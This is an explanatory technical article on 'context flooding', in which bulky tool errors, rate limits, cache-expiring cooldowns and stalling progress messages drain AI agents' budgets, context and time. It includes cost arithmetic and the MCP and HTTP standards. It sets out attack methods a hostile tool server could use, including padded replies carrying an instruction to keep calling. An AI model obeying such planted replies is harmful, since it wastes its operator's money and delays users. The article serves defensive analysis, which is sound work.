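# Context flooding: how verbose errors, rate limits and slow tools drain AI agents

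## How agents read, store and pay for tool replies

Context flooding happens when bulky or repeated tool replies fill an AI agent's context, the text it works from, whether by design or by accident. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools, reading the results and deciding the next step. A tool can be any service that a program can reach, such as a search engine, database or code runner, and a tool reply is anything it sends back, including errors. Agents usually keep these replies and read them again at every later step, so an overlong reply or a recurring error continues to use resources long after the call that produced it. The harm can be a higher bill, a failed task or lost time, and one often occurs without the others. For example, a run can cost ten times the usual amount and still finish correctly, and a slow server can delay an agent for an hour while adding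 almost nothing to the bill.

### One task through the loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare tomorrow's weather in five cities and recommend one for an outdoor event. The agent has a single tool, which looks up forecasts. An ordinary program called the host runs the loop, assembles each model input and passes tool calls and replies back and forth. The host first sends the model its standing instructions, a description of the tool and the user's request. The model can only produce text, so it cannot contact the weather service itself. Instead, it writes a structured request containing the tool's name and the argument "Lisbon". The host recognises the request, calls the weather service and receives a forecast.

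The host then appends the request and the forecast to the history and sends the whole history back to the model, because the model retains nothing between calls. The model reads the instructions, the question and the Lisbon forecast from the beginning, then requests the Porto forecast. If it looks up one city at a time, the task takes six model calls: five to request forecasts and one to write the answer. By the end, the model has read the Lisbon forecast five times, the Porto forecast four times and so on, for a total of fifteen readings, which go unnoticed because the forecasts are so short.

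Some hosts rebuild the conversation history for each call, while others rely on the model's provider to store it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Persistent Billable State* that earlier tool output can end up in later billable input under both designs. They call this retained text "persistent billable state".

Providers bill text in tokens, units that are often a few characters long, and usually charge a higher rate for output than for input. Each model call costs its input tokens times the input rate plus its output tokens times the output rate, and a session costs the sum of its calls. If every call re-reads everything before it, the input cost grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. At a hypothetical but plausible input price of $3 per million tokens, a tool reply of 8,000 tokens costs 2.4 cents to read once and $1.20 if it stays in the history for fifty calls.

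Prompt caching, a provider's discount on input that repeats the beginning of a recent call, reduces this cost. The host adds new text at the end, so most of each input repeats the previous one, and an oversized reply is soon discounted too. But cached tokens still take up just as much of the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account in one call. As the history approaches that maximum, the host has to shorten it or the run stops. Hosts often do this by compaction, which means replacing earlier parts with a summary.

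Many hosts connect to tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to systems built on MCP, describes how the protocol divides work between the server, the client and the model. The server registers each tool with a name, a free-text description and a schema for the inputs. The client, which is inside the host, manages the connection to that server, and the model picks tools based on their descriptions.

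MCP leaves the host to decide what to remember. The version of 28 July 2026 makes individual protocol requests stateless, but as Zhang and colleagues observe, the conversation still accumulates on the host's side. MCP also recommends that clients check structured results against a declared schema. This check mostly covers form, so a forecast of 50,000 tokens can pass unless the schema limits length.

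### What a rate-limit error consumes

The weather service might answer the third request with a rate-limit error. In HTTP, the protocol of the web, this is status code 429, which means the client has sent too many requests. The response includes an error body of text or markup, and sometimes a Retry-After header, which states how long the client should wait before trying again. The host typically passes the error to the model as a tool reply (MCP has its own rules for reporting errors), and the error body becomes part of the history, just as a forecast would.

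A verbose error reply takes up context space. A single sentence with a waiting time needs perhaps twenty tokens, while a complete HTML error page, with its styling and scripts, can run to thousands, and a model that tries four times may end up with four copies. Of the reply's effects, this one matters most for whether the task succeeds, because when space runs low, the host may cut the Lisbon forecast or the user's own conditions for the event.

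The error also costs money. A long error body adds its tokens to the input of every later call. Even a short one is expensive if the model handles the retry, because each attempt needs a new model call that processes the entire history again to request the same forecast. A host that retries in its own code, without going back to the model, avoids the expense of these extra calls.

Tool calls can also make an agent wait, either for the time set by the server's Retry-After value or because the server is slow. Waiting uses no tokens, but it can raise the bill somewhat. Providers keep cached input only for a limited period, so after a long cooldown (a period during which a server refuses further requests) the next model call may be billed at the full input rate again. Delay can also leave a correct answer with little value, for example when a user needs a recommendation by noon and gets it at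 two o'clock.

### Two errors with the same number

A 429 can also come from the model's provider, and people who read an agent's logs easily confuse the two.

Providers limit how much each customer may use in a given period, commonly in both tokens and requests per minute. When the host exceeds a limit, the provider rejects the model call before any model reads it. The agent cannot take its next step until the host's code waits and resends the call. The error text comes from a company with which the host's operator has an account, and it normally never enters the model's context. The rejection delays the task, or makes it fail if the host gives up.

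When the 429 comes from a tool, the model still works and can read the error and react to it. Whoever runs the tool server may have written the whole message, or the server may have passed on an error page from another service it fetches data from. Only a tool's 429 lets an outsider add text to the agent's history, so it is the kind that matters for context flooding.

Tool errors can also push the host over the model provider's rate limit, because they lengthen the history and each model call then uses more of the tokens-per-minute allowance. The log shows a 429 from the provider, even though the tool errors caused it. Buying a higher limit will get the agent running again, but will also let it spend money faster on the same useless text.

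### What the attacker controls

In the threat model of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker controls only the content that a remote tool returns. The agent may already use the tool, which is either malicious from the start or compromised later. The attacker does not have the victim's credentials, cannot access files or the internal network, cannot see hidden instructions, and cannot influence the model or its provider. The attack does not depend on private data, so it can use a tool as simple as a public weather lookup. Anyone who runs a server also controls when it replies, so adding timing to the threat model extends it to slow tools and invented cooldowns.

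An attacker can't force the agent to call a malicious tool. The first call has to come out of an ordinary task, and each later one depends on the model judging that the tool is still useful. The tool therefore does best by keeping a plausible piece of work going for as long as possible. Zhang and colleagues argue that agents are open to this because the model chooses its next step by looking at the task, while the host keeps the running total of tokens and dollars. Unless the host passes that total on, the model can't take it into account when deciding whether to stop. A rate-limit error probably suits the attacker better than most replies, because trying again later is the correct response to a genuine one.

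Prompt injection is the better-known danger in tool replies, and it works differently from context flooding. In prompt injection, a tool fetches a web page or file that contains hostile instructions, and the model may follow them because, as Shen and colleagues put it, it cannot reliably tell retrieved data from commands. The attacker wants to change what the agent does, for example by making it leak or delete a document. Context flooding can leave the agent's goal unchanged. The agent keeps trying to compare five forecasts, and the attacker benefits from the repeated attempts. Shen and colleagues also treat the two separately. They classify trapping agents in resource-consuming loops as resource abuse, and recommend quotas and monitoring of data flows. For prompt injection, they recommend isolating outside content from the rest of the context.

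In practice, context flooding and prompt injection can overlap. The simplest attack that Zhang and colleagues built returns padding along with an instruction that encourages another tool call, and most people would call an instruction planted in a tool reply prompt injection. The two are therefore easier to tell apart by aim than by technique. A filter that looks for planted commands might stop that particular attack, but it would miss a 429 with a ten-page error body and a request to wait, because that reply contains no planted command.

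The same damage often happens without an attacker. A weather service on a free plan may have a real quota of a few requests per minute. Its developer may have left debugging output on, or a gateway in front of it may answer every refused request with a full branded web page. The agent's history fills up as it would under attack, and the host usually cannot tell from the reply whether anyone meant harm. Even without errors, paying again for old tool replies is a normal cost of continuing a task, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Inputs and outputs have also been getting longer. Zhang and colleagues cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, in which average sequence length rose from under 2,000 tokens in late 2023 to over 5,400 in late 2025. That average covers all kinds of use, and agents on long tasks can far exceed it.

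### Where the idea of denial of wallet comes from

Deliberate attacks of this kind have a history in cloud computing, where customers pay for what they use, so an attacker can run up their bills by making them use more. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* cites a November 2008 blog post in which Hoff wrote about "Economic Denial of Sustainability".

The current name, denial of wallet, comes from serverless computing, in which a cloud platform runs a developer's functions on demand and bills by how often and how long they run. *Denial of Wallet* (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021) defined the attack as the intentional, massive and continual triggering of such functions until the victim's usage bill becomes ruinous. In an ordinary denial-of-service attack, a flood of requests makes a service unusable, but a serverless platform adds capacity to handle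 the flood, so the service stays up and its owner pays for the extra work. The phrase was already in use, including in a report on serverless risks by the security non-profit OWASP (Open Worldwide Application Security Project). Kelly and colleagues knew of no publicly recorded attack at the time, and their account of how one might proceed was largely theoretical.

Two of their observations carry over well to agents. First, because the attack aims to run up a bill, it can be slow. They describe "leeches", programs that call a function at an ordinary rate until someone notices. Second, a cap on running time or on the number of requests limits the bill, but an attacker who uses up the cap locks out legitimate users, which makes the attack a denial of service again. Zhang and colleagues describe the same trade-off for agents. A session budget limits how much the flood can add to the bill, but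 the flood can exhaust that budget before the task is done.

In the serverless case the attacker sends the requests, but with a flooding tool the victim's own agent sends them and the attacker only has to reply. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* still described the first arrangement. It covered applications that let users "conduct excessive and uncontrolled inferences" (an inference is one run of the model), and in its denial-of-wallet scenario an attacker generates operations at the service's expense.

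OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August 2026, moving unbounded consumption from tenth place to sixth. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, the entry now focuses on cost asymmetry instead of denial of service. In the new wording, "attackers can trigger disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves". The entry lists manipulated workflows alongside crafted prompts and stolen credentials as ways to do this, which brings it much closer to describing a hostile tool.

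The higher rank is better evidence that practitioners are concerned about the risk than that it occurs often. Three quarters of the ranking came from a vote among practitioners and one quarter from incident records, and Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) attributes this entry's rise to the voters. OWASP puts the risks of models that have tools to call and memory between sessions in a separate Top 10 for agentic applications. The entry on unbounded consumption refers readers to that second list, and context flooding falls under both lists.

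The new edition of the OWASP LLM Top 10 describes re-reading as a source of cost. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* quotes a passage in which the cost of a turn rises from roughly $0.001 at the start of a session to about $0.50 by turn 100, with no single request large enough to trigger a rate limit. If the cost rises linearly, one such session costs about $25. The security company Forcepoint simulated a related scenario from the same entry, in which a poisoned source keeps giving a research agent new subtopics. The unprotected agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10, while one with a call budget, a depth limit and an automatic stop made a single call for $0.02. Forcepoint chose the price per call and the limit of 500 calls for the demonstration, so the $10 does not estimate real losses. The company said it had not yet seen this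 scenario outside a simulation.

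## The arithmetic of repeated input, retries and waiting

Re-reading makes each turn of a session cost more than the last, and a short formula gives the total. Let P be the number of tokens in the first model call, which holds the instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request. Suppose that every call leads to one tool reply of T tokens, and that the host adds each reply to the history. The first call then processes P tokens, the second P + T, the third P + 2T, and the Nth P + (N−1)T. Over N calls the total input is

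N·P + N(N−1)/2 · T

Zhang and colleagues derive the same expression. Its first term is the starting prompt, which the model reads once per call. The second term counts the readings of tool replies. The model reads the first reply N−1 times, the second N−2 times, and so on down to one, for a total of N(N−1)/2. The six calls of the weather task therefore give the fifteen readings counted earlier. When N is large, the total is close to N²/2, so doubling the calls roughly quadruples the readings.

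The formula assumes that the host keeps every reply in full and never compacts the history, that all replies have the same length, and that each model call leads to a single tool call. Equal length only simplifies the calculation. If the replies differ, one can multiply the length of each by the number of later calls. In a run of ten calls, a page that arrives after the first call adds nine times as much input as the same page arriving after the ninth. The assumption of no compaction matters more. Compaction cuts the history back each time it runs, so over a long session the total grows roughly in proportion to N, although the slope may be steep.

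The formula also leaves out the model's output, which is usually safe. *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* (Smith, 2026) describes a study of coding agents whose high cost came from input tokens rather than output. Leaving out output would be unsafe for a tool that makes the model write at great length, because providers commonly charge about five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens.

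### Ten failed calls

Suppose an agent starts with a 10,000-token prompt and calls a tool that fails every time. In one case, each failure returns a 14,000-token HTML page, and in the other, a 220-token structured error. Both error sizes are illustrative, and the next section gives measured ones.

| | Error page (14,000 tokens) | Structured error (220 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Input in the tenth call | 136,000 | 11,980 |
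| Total input over ten calls | 730,000 | 109,900 |
| Total input over twenty calls | 2,860,000 | 241,800 |

Doubling the number of calls nearly quadruples the total input when the errors are long pages. With short errors, the total slightly more than doubles, because most of the input is still the starting prompt. The accumulated long pages are longer than the starting prompt by the third call, while the short errors don't reach that point until the 92nd.

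The measured amplification depends on the baseline. Zhang and colleagues divide a session's total input by the input of its first call, which gives 73 for the long pages and 11 for the short errors. Dividing the long-page total by the short-error total gives 6.6. Ten calls to a tool that returned nothing would still score 10 on the first measure, so a high score can come from a long session as well as from a hostile one.

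### How soon the window fills

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, has a context window of 200,000 tokens. In the example, thirteen error pages bring the history to 192,000 tokens, and the fourteenth brings it to 206,000, which is over the limit. It would take 864 of the structured errors to exceed the limit.

Context windows have since grown. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of a million tokens for all four of the company's latest models, which the 71st page would overflow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens but a maximum input of 922,000, because the window also has to hold the model's answer, so the 66th page would exceed the input limit.

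A larger context window delays the point at which a task fails, but it also allows a much larger bill. The 14 calls that fit into 200,000 tokens process 1.4 million tokens in total, while the 71 calls that fit into a million process 35.5 million. A window five times as large therefore allows 25 times the input. A small window acts as a crude spending limit because the task fails when the window is full, and users lose that limit when they move to a newer model with a larger window.

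Some providers also raise the price per token once a prompt is long. OpenAI doubles the input rate for GPT-6 Astra on the whole of any request above 272,000 tokens, which in the example begins with the twentieth call. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists the small model Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts up to 100,000 tokens and $0.50 above that. The error pages push the prompt past that threshold on the eighth call. But Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* set one rate per token across the whole window for those two models.

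### Retries in software and retries by the model

A tool call often passes through several programs, and each may have its own retry rule. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on running large services, describes three layers of software above a database. For each request it receives, a layer makes one attempt and up to three retries, so one user action can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on the database. If the database was failing because it was overloaded, the retries make the overload worse.

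Pan's *Retry Budgets for LLM Agents* gives 243 requests for three retries at each of five layers, which is 3 to the fifth power. This omits the first attempt at each layer. Including it, as Google does, gives 4 to the fifth power, or 1,024 requests.

An agent can have the same three layers. The tool server may retry its requests to an outside weather service, the host may retry its calls to the tool server, and the model may decide to call the tool again. Sixty-four requests can then reach the weather service, though the model makes only four tool calls and only four errors enter the history. The other sixty requests add no tokens, but they take time. If every request times out after 20 seconds, the model waits 320 seconds for each error, and the user waits more than 21 minutes for all four.

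Depending on which program makes them, 64 attempts can add no model calls or a very large number. Retries in the host's own code bypass the model, but with 100,000 tokens of history, three retries by the model use at least 300,000 input tokens, though each request might be only fifty tokens long. Pan points out that an HTTP-level retry rule has no information about this token use. If a program outside the agent restarts the whole task after a failure, the total grows further. Four runs of the ten-call example would process 2.92 million tokens.

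Pan also considers an agent whose steps each fail a fifth of the time. With three steps, the agent makes 3.75 calls on average, 25% more than it needs. Pan estimates that token use rises much more, to between 1.7 and 1.9 times the baseline for three steps and between 2.2 and 2.5 times for five.

The formula above only partly supports this. If the agent repeats each step until it succeeds, errors are as long as normal results, and the starting prompt is negligible, the expected input grows by a factor of about 1.9 for three steps, which matches Pan's figure, but only 1.7 for five. With short errors and a long starting prompt, the increase falls towards 25%. Pan's figure for five steps therefore seems too high unless the errors are longer than the results they replace, which can happen and is the case that matters for context flooding.

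### Sleeping and polling

If a tool returns a rate-limit error with a Retry-After value of ten minutes, the host can wait that long and resend the request without adding the error to the model's context. The wait then uses no tokens.

If the host passes the error to the model instead, the model can't pause on its own, because it runs only when the host calls it. It can poll, which means calling the same tool again to see whether the answer has changed. Each poll resends the full history, according to Anthropic's *prompt caching* guide for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, so twenty polls on a context of 100,000 tokens reprocess at least two million tokens. The total is 2,038,000 if each poll adds 200 tokens of request and reply, and 4.66 million if each brings back another 14,000-token error page.

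A host can also give the model a tool that waits for a stated time. The model then needs one call to start the wait and another to continue afterwards, however long the wait lasts. The model still decides how long to wait, but makes far fewer calls than it would by polling.

### What caching does to the price

Providers discount cached input because caching saves computation. The provider stores the intermediate states the model computed for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them if a later call begins in exactly the same way. It charges a little more than the normal input rate to write text into the cache and much less to read it back. Current terms, as multiples of the normal rate, are as follows.

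| | Default lifetime | Price to write | Price to read | Longer lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 minutes | 1.25 | 0.1 on most models, 0.05 on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, 0.025 on Fable 5.1 | 1 hour, at 2 to write |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | at least 30 minutes | 1.25 | 0.1 on most models, 0.05 on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra | at least 12 hours, at 2.5 to write |

In an example from OpenAI, ten requests share the same beginning. Without caching, the shared beginning costs ten times the price of processing it once. With caching, one write and nine reads cost 2.15 times that price at the most common rates.

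An agent's history grows, so the sum is a little longer. Write w for the price of writing and r for the price of reading. Every token enters the cache once and the model reads it back on each later call, which gives an input cost, in units of the normal token price, of

w · (P + (N−1)T) + r · ((N−1)P + (N−1)(N−2)/2 · T)

At the rates for Claude Opus 5.5, which start at $4 per million input tokens, caching cuts the cost of the ten calls from $2.92 to $0.80 with long error pages and from $0.44 to $0.08 with short errors. The calls with long pages therefore go from costing 6.6 times as much as those with short errors to costing 10 times as much. Repeated text at the discounted price makes up 89% of the input with short errors but only 81% with long pages, because each new page first has to be written to the cache at more than the full price.

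With caching, the formula still contains the square of N, multiplied by r. In the run of 71 calls that fills a window of a million tokens, caching at these rates reduces the input bill from $142 to about $12, of which 58% is for cache reads. Real sessions follow the same pattern. *expensively quadratic*, from exe.dev, which develops the coding agent Shelley, breaks down the cost of one conversation that came to $12.93. Cache reads made up half the cost by the time the context reached 27,500 tokens, and 87% by the end. The cost curves of 250 other sampled conversations varied a good deal, partly because the cost of cache reads depends on the number of tokens times the number of calls, and two conversations of the same length can differ widely in calls.

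Alderson, in *Watch out for cache read costs*, works through a hypothetical session that starts at 60,000 tokens and adds 5,500 per turn, with every repeated token read from the cache. On Claude Opus 5, 20 turns cost $2.32 and 100 turns cost $21.34, about nine times as much for five times the turns. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is cheaper for 20 turns, at $2.16, but its cost rises to $36.20 for 100 turns because it has the same price step at 272,000 tokens as GPT-6 Astra. A tool that prolongs a session can therefore raise both the number of tokens and the price per token.

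Caching can also make it expensive to delete old text. A cached prompt can be reused only up to the first token that differs, and OpenAI warns that compacting or truncating earlier text can reset this reuse. If the host deletes the first error page from the history after ten calls, the eight pages behind it no longer match the stored version, so 112,000 tokens have to enter the cache again at 25 times the price of reading them. The deletion saves 14,000 cached tokens on each later call, so at Opus 5.5 rates it would take 192 further calls to recover the expense. Deleting the page is useful for freeing room, but a host that also wants to save money has to shorten the reply before the model first sees it.

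### Cooldowns longer than the cache's lifetime

Each use of a cached prompt renews its lifetime, so an agent keeps the discount unless it waits too long between calls. In *Synchronous long tool call*, an illustration by the consultancy Zivtech, a six-minute test run outlasts Anthropic's five-minute cache. The next call has to write the history to the cache again at 1.25 times the normal rate instead of reading it at 0.1 times, so the history costs 12.5 times as much.

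The jump is larger on models with cheaper cache reads, at 25 times for Opus 5.5 and 50 times for Fable 5.1. On Opus 5.5, 100,000 tokens of history cost 2 cents if the next call is made before the cache expires and 50 cents if it is made after. Anthropic counts the cache's five-minute lifetime from the start of the model call that last used it, so part of the five minutes passes while the model writes its answer, before the tool receives the request.

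A single late call costs little, but polling through a long wait is expensive. The table below compares three ways to get through a two-hour cooldown with the same history on Opus 5.5, using the default cache and ignoring the few tokens each check adds.

| During the cooldown | Model calls | Input tokens | Input cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host sleeps, then calls the model once | 1 | 100,000 | $0.50 |
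| The model checks every six minutes | 20 | 2,000,000 | $10.00 |
| The model checks every four minutes | 30 | 3,000,000 | $0.60 |

Checking every four minutes processes 50% more tokens than checking every six, but costs about a seventeenth as much. A server's reasonable-sounding instruction to retry in six minutes therefore sets almost the worst interval for an agent on these terms. A hostile server could set that interval deliberately, because providers publish their cache lifetimes.

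With the one-hour cache, the six-minute checks would cost about $1.20, of which $0.80 is for writing the history once at the higher rate and $0.40 is for reading it twenty times. OpenAI's default cache lifetime is 30 minutes, so a six-minute cooldown keeps the discount and only a wait longer than 30 minutes would remove it. Some older OpenAI models, depending on their settings, typically keep unused entries for only five to ten minutes.

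Losing the cache can also trigger a 429 from the model's provider. Anthropic does not count cache hits against a customer's rate limit, so if an agent with 100,000 tokens of history returns from a cooldown after its cache has expired, all of those tokens count. If several agents were waiting for the same tool, they may all return at once.

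## What servers send with a rate-limit error, and what agent software does with it

The two error sizes in the ten-call example are close to real ones. Cloudflare, which relays and protects traffic for many websites, measured its own rate-limit error at 14,252 tokens as a web page and 221 tokens as compact text. Both versions comply with the HTTP standards, which define what a 429 means but leave its length to the server. The programs between the server and the model determine how much of the error reaches the model. They can retry the request, wait, discard parts of the response or copy all of it into the agent's history.

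### What the standards require

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes the HTTP standards in numbered documents called RFCs. Capitalised words show how binding each rule is: MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD a recommendation that implementers need a good reason to ignore, and MAY an option. RFC 6585 defines status 429. According to the passage that hjjae2 reproduces in *RFC 6585 Additional HTTP Status Codes*, the response SHOULD include details that explain the condition and MAY include a Retry-After header. The accompanying example is an HTML page that explains a quota of 50 requests an hour in two sentences, but the recommendation doesn't limit how long the explanation can be.

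RFC 9110, the IETF's *HTTP Semantics*, defines the Retry-After header. Its value is either a whole number of seconds or a date. http.dev's *Retry-After* shows examples of the header sent with a 429, with a 503 during maintenance and with a redirect. The format has no upper limit, so a wait of 31,536,000 seconds (one year) is valid.

The Retry-After header is optional, so a client can't count on getting it. API Evangelist, which catalogues the interface descriptions that companies publish, lists 229 providers that declare Retry-After, though a provider can declare the header and never send it. The header also comes too late to prevent a refusal. The IETF draft standard *RateLimit Fields for HTTP* (2022) describes Retry-After as only a partial way to communicate quotas. Some servers already send another header with the number of requests left in the current period, which lets a client slow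 down before it reaches the limit.

A newer standard, *Problem Details for HTTP APIs* (RFC 9457; Nottingham, Wilde and Dalal, 2023), defines a common format for error bodies in JSON, a text format for structured data. It includes a few standard fields, such as a title, the status code and an explanation of the particular case, and a server can add others. A program can then find the cause of a failure without interpreting prose. But the standard doesn't limit the length of the explanation or the number of added fields, so a bulky error can also comply with it.

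### One error in three formats

Cloudflare often answers a request on a website's behalf, for example when a visitor exceeds a quota the site's owner has set. In that case it returns error 1015 with status 429. In 2026 it began offering these errors in Markdown (plain text with light formatting) and JSON, and compared both with its existing web page.

| Format | Bytes | Tokens | Fewer bytes than HTML | Fewer tokens than HTML |
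|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 46,645 | 14,252 | | |
| Markdown | 798 | 221 | 98.3% | 98.4% |
| JSON | 970 | 256 | 97.9% | 98.2% |

Cloudflare advertises a reduction of more than 98% in both size and tokens. The token counts support this, but the JSON version's reduction in bytes falls just short of that figure.

Cloudflare was measuring its own product, on a single error, against a web page it had also designed. It counted tokens with cl100k_base, one of OpenAI's older schemes for splitting text, so the counts for current models will differ somewhat. The sizes are easy to check because every site on Cloudflare's network returns the error at a fixed test address. They are for the raw response, and most of the web page is markup and styling, so a tool that extracts the visible text before passing it on would get much of the reduction in tokens without the new formats. Cloudflare also claims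 that the new formats lead to fewer wasted retries and faster recovery, but it reports no trial in which agents received the different versions.

That claim is plausible, because the structured versions contain information that a bare 429 lacks: an error category, whether a retry can help, how many seconds to wait, and whether the site's owner has to act. Of the ten categories of error in this family, only the rate-limit category comes with advice to wait and try again. The others cover problems such as blocked countries, legal restrictions and faulty site settings, which an identical retry will rarely fix. An agent that gets a page headed "Sorry, you have been blocked" may not be able to tell these cases apart.

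For error 1015, the advice is to wait thirty seconds, double the wait after each further refusal and stop after five retries. An agent that uses all five retries waits fifteen and a half minutes in total. The last wait is eight minutes, which is longer than Anthropic's default prompt cache lasts.

Cloudflare sends the compact versions only to clients that request them. An HTTP request can include an Accept header, which lists the formats the client wants. If the header names Markdown or JSON, Cloudflare sends that format. If it contains only `*/*`, which means any format will do, Cloudflare sends the full HTML page that browsers get. The company urges developers of agent software to request Markdown or JSON by default, which takes a one-line change. Without that change, their agents keep receiving the HTML page, which uses 64 times as many tokens.

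The new formats also cover only errors that Cloudflare generates itself. They first covered Cloudflare's own error family, and Cloudflare later extended them to ten server errors, adding a Retry-After header to those worth retrying. When a website's own server produces a server error, Cloudflare passes it through unchanged. The weather service in the earlier example could therefore use Cloudflare and still send its own bulky error page.

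### How the waiting time gets lost

Suppose the weather service replies with status 429, a Retry-After of 600 seconds and a long HTML page. An HTTP library inside the tool server receives the response and gives the tool's code the status, headers and body separately. The model later reads only text, so the waiting time reaches the model only if some program copies it from the header into that text.

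What the model receives depends on the tool's code, which was often written without agents in mind. If the code returns only the status, the model can see that the service refused the request but not when to try again, which can lead to the repeated polling described earlier. Code that returns the whole body may still omit the waiting time if the server sends it only in a header. One sentence stating that time would give the model all the information it can use. Cloudflare's structured errors repeat the waiting time in the body, so even a tool that ignores headers can pass it on.

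### How long client software is willing to wait

The HTTP library can also handle the 429 itself, so that the error never reaches the model. The retry feature in urllib3, a widely used HTTP library for Python, follows Retry-After by default on status 429 and two other codes. By default it retries only some kinds of request, including GET, which programs normally use to look something up, but not POST, which they use to submit data. It would therefore wait and retry a tool server's request to a weather service, which is typically a GET, but not a host's call to a remote MCP server, which is a POST.

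When a server gives no waiting time, urllib3 chooses its own pauses, each at most 120 seconds. For a long time it had no limit on waits that a server requested. According to its documentation, urllib3 sleeps for the time given in the header, and one of its tests checks that a value of 3600 produces a 3,600-second sleep. A one-year value would have stopped the program for that long unless something else interrupted it.

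That changed on 7 January 2026 with version 2.6.3, which caps Retry-After at six hours, according to urllib3's *Changelog*. Six hours is still far longer than most people will wait for an agent, and the cap applies to each wait separately. pradyunsg.me's *API documentation*, a sample page generated from urllib3's code, lists a default of ten retries for a new retry policy. A server that sends a Retry-After of six hours or more every time could therefore delay one request by sixty hours.

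The changelog gives a security advisory number for a decompression fix in the same release, but not for the new cap. The project seems to have regarded unlimited waiting as a poor default rather than a vulnerability, and there seems to be no published advisory on uncapped waits in other HTTP clients. That may be reasonable for ordinary software, because people choose most of the servers it contacts and would notice if it stopped, but an agent may contact a server that nobody chose while nobody is watching.

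Other clients set their own limits. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, for example, caps the value in *aviso 2.0.0*, the client library for its notification service.

Cloudflare's sample code for handling its structured errors doesn't limit how long an agent waits. The code checks for a line that identifies the error as Cloudflare's, reads the number of seconds from the body and sleeps for that long. Any server can send that line followed by any number, so a hostile tool can use the short format to waste an agent's time, even though the format removes most of the tokens an error would otherwise use.

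The model provider's own client library, or SDK (software development kit), usually handles retries between the host and the provider. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* explains that the company's SDKs retry suitable rate-limit errors and follow Retry-After. It warns developers to allow for these retries before adding their own retry loop, because failed requests also count towards the per-minute limits. Some 429s from OpenAI mean that a prepaid balance has run out or that the customer has reached a spending limit, and waiting doesn't fix these. The client has to read the error code in the body to tell which kind it has.

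| Client code | Where it gets the waiting time | Maximum wait |
|---|---|---|
| urllib3 before 2.6.3 | Retry-After header | None |
| urllib3 2.6.3 and later | Retry-After header | 6 hours by default, adjustable |
| ECMWF's aviso | Retry-After header | Capped in the code |
| OpenAI's SDKs | Retry-After header | None stated in the guide |
| Cloudflare's sample code | Field in the error body | None |

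A cap on retry waits matters least for OpenAI's SDKs, because a model provider earns money when customers use its models and has no obvious reason to make them wait a year. The operator of an outside tool may have such a reason.

### What MCP passes to the model

If the HTTP library gives up or never retries, the tool server has to report the failure to the host. MCP has two kinds of error for this. A protocol error usually means that the request itself was wrong, for example because it named a tool that doesn't exist. A tool execution error means that the call was valid but the work failed. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), in its revision of 28 July 2026, counts failed requests to outside services as tool execution errors, so a 429 from the weather service is one. Clients SHOULD give tool execution errors to the model so that it can correct its mistake, and MAY also give it protocol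 errors.

The same document requires servers to clean up their output, but it sets no maximum length for a result or an error.

A long page can easily reach the model through MCP's SDK for the programming language TypeScript. When a tool's code fails, it typically throws an exception, an internal signal that carries a message. Model Context Protocol's *Errors* explains that the SDK catches the exception and turns its message into the text that the model reads. If a developer includes the response body in that message, perhaps to make debugging easier, the model receives the entire page.

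The SDK also doesn't check error results against the tool's declared schema, so a schema that limits the length of forecasts doesn't limit the length of errors.

MCP's developers have deliberately moved more errors to where the model can see them. The November 2025 revision reclassified invalid inputs as tool execution errors (Model Context Protocol, 2025). In May 2026, a contributor proposed a matching change to GitHub's tool server (blackwell-systems, 2026). When an agent supplies a number where the tool expects text, the change replaces a bare error code with an explanation the agent can act on. A short explanation probably uses far fewer tokens than the blind retries it prevents. But error text of any length can reach the model the same way, and MCP leaves it to hosts to shorten it.

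A gateway in front of the tool server can also refuse the host's call with a 429. The July revision makes this kind of rate limiting easier because every HTTP request now names its method and tool in the headers, so a gateway can count calls to a particular tool without reading the message body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The gateway's refusal is an ordinary HTTP error and fits neither of MCP's two kinds of error. The host's code largely determines whether the model sees an entire web page, a short notice or just a failed call.

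### Timeouts and progress messages

While an HTTP library sleeps inside a tool server, the host may receive nothing and can't tell whether the tool is working, waiting or stuck. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) recommends that the host set a timeout for every request and cancel the request when it expires, but doesn't suggest a length. The tool server SHOULD then stop, but it MAY ignore the cancellation if it can't interrupt the work. The agent can carry on in either case, though the server may keep sleeping for hours after the request is cancelled.

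A short timeout would also end legitimate long jobs, so MCP lets a server report progress. A client can ask for progress messages when it makes a request, and it MAY restart the timeout clock each time one arrives. Model Context Protocol's *Progress* (2026) lets the server choose how often to send them. Each message must contain a higher number than the last, but the number can be a fraction and the server doesn't have to state a total. A server could report 0.9, then 0.99, then 0.999, and never finish. If the client restarts a 60-second clock every time, one message every 50 seconds keeps the call open indefinitely.

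To guard against stalling, MCP recommends a maximum timeout that applies regardless of progress. This is a SHOULD, so a client without a maximum can still comply with the specification. The wording is the same in Model Context Protocol (2025) and the July revision. The progress rules also recommend that both sides limit the rate of messages to prevent flooding, but this doesn't stop a server that sends one a minute. Progress messages go to the client software, and the rules don't require the host to show them to the model. A tool that stalls in this way therefore makes the user wait but may add no tokens.

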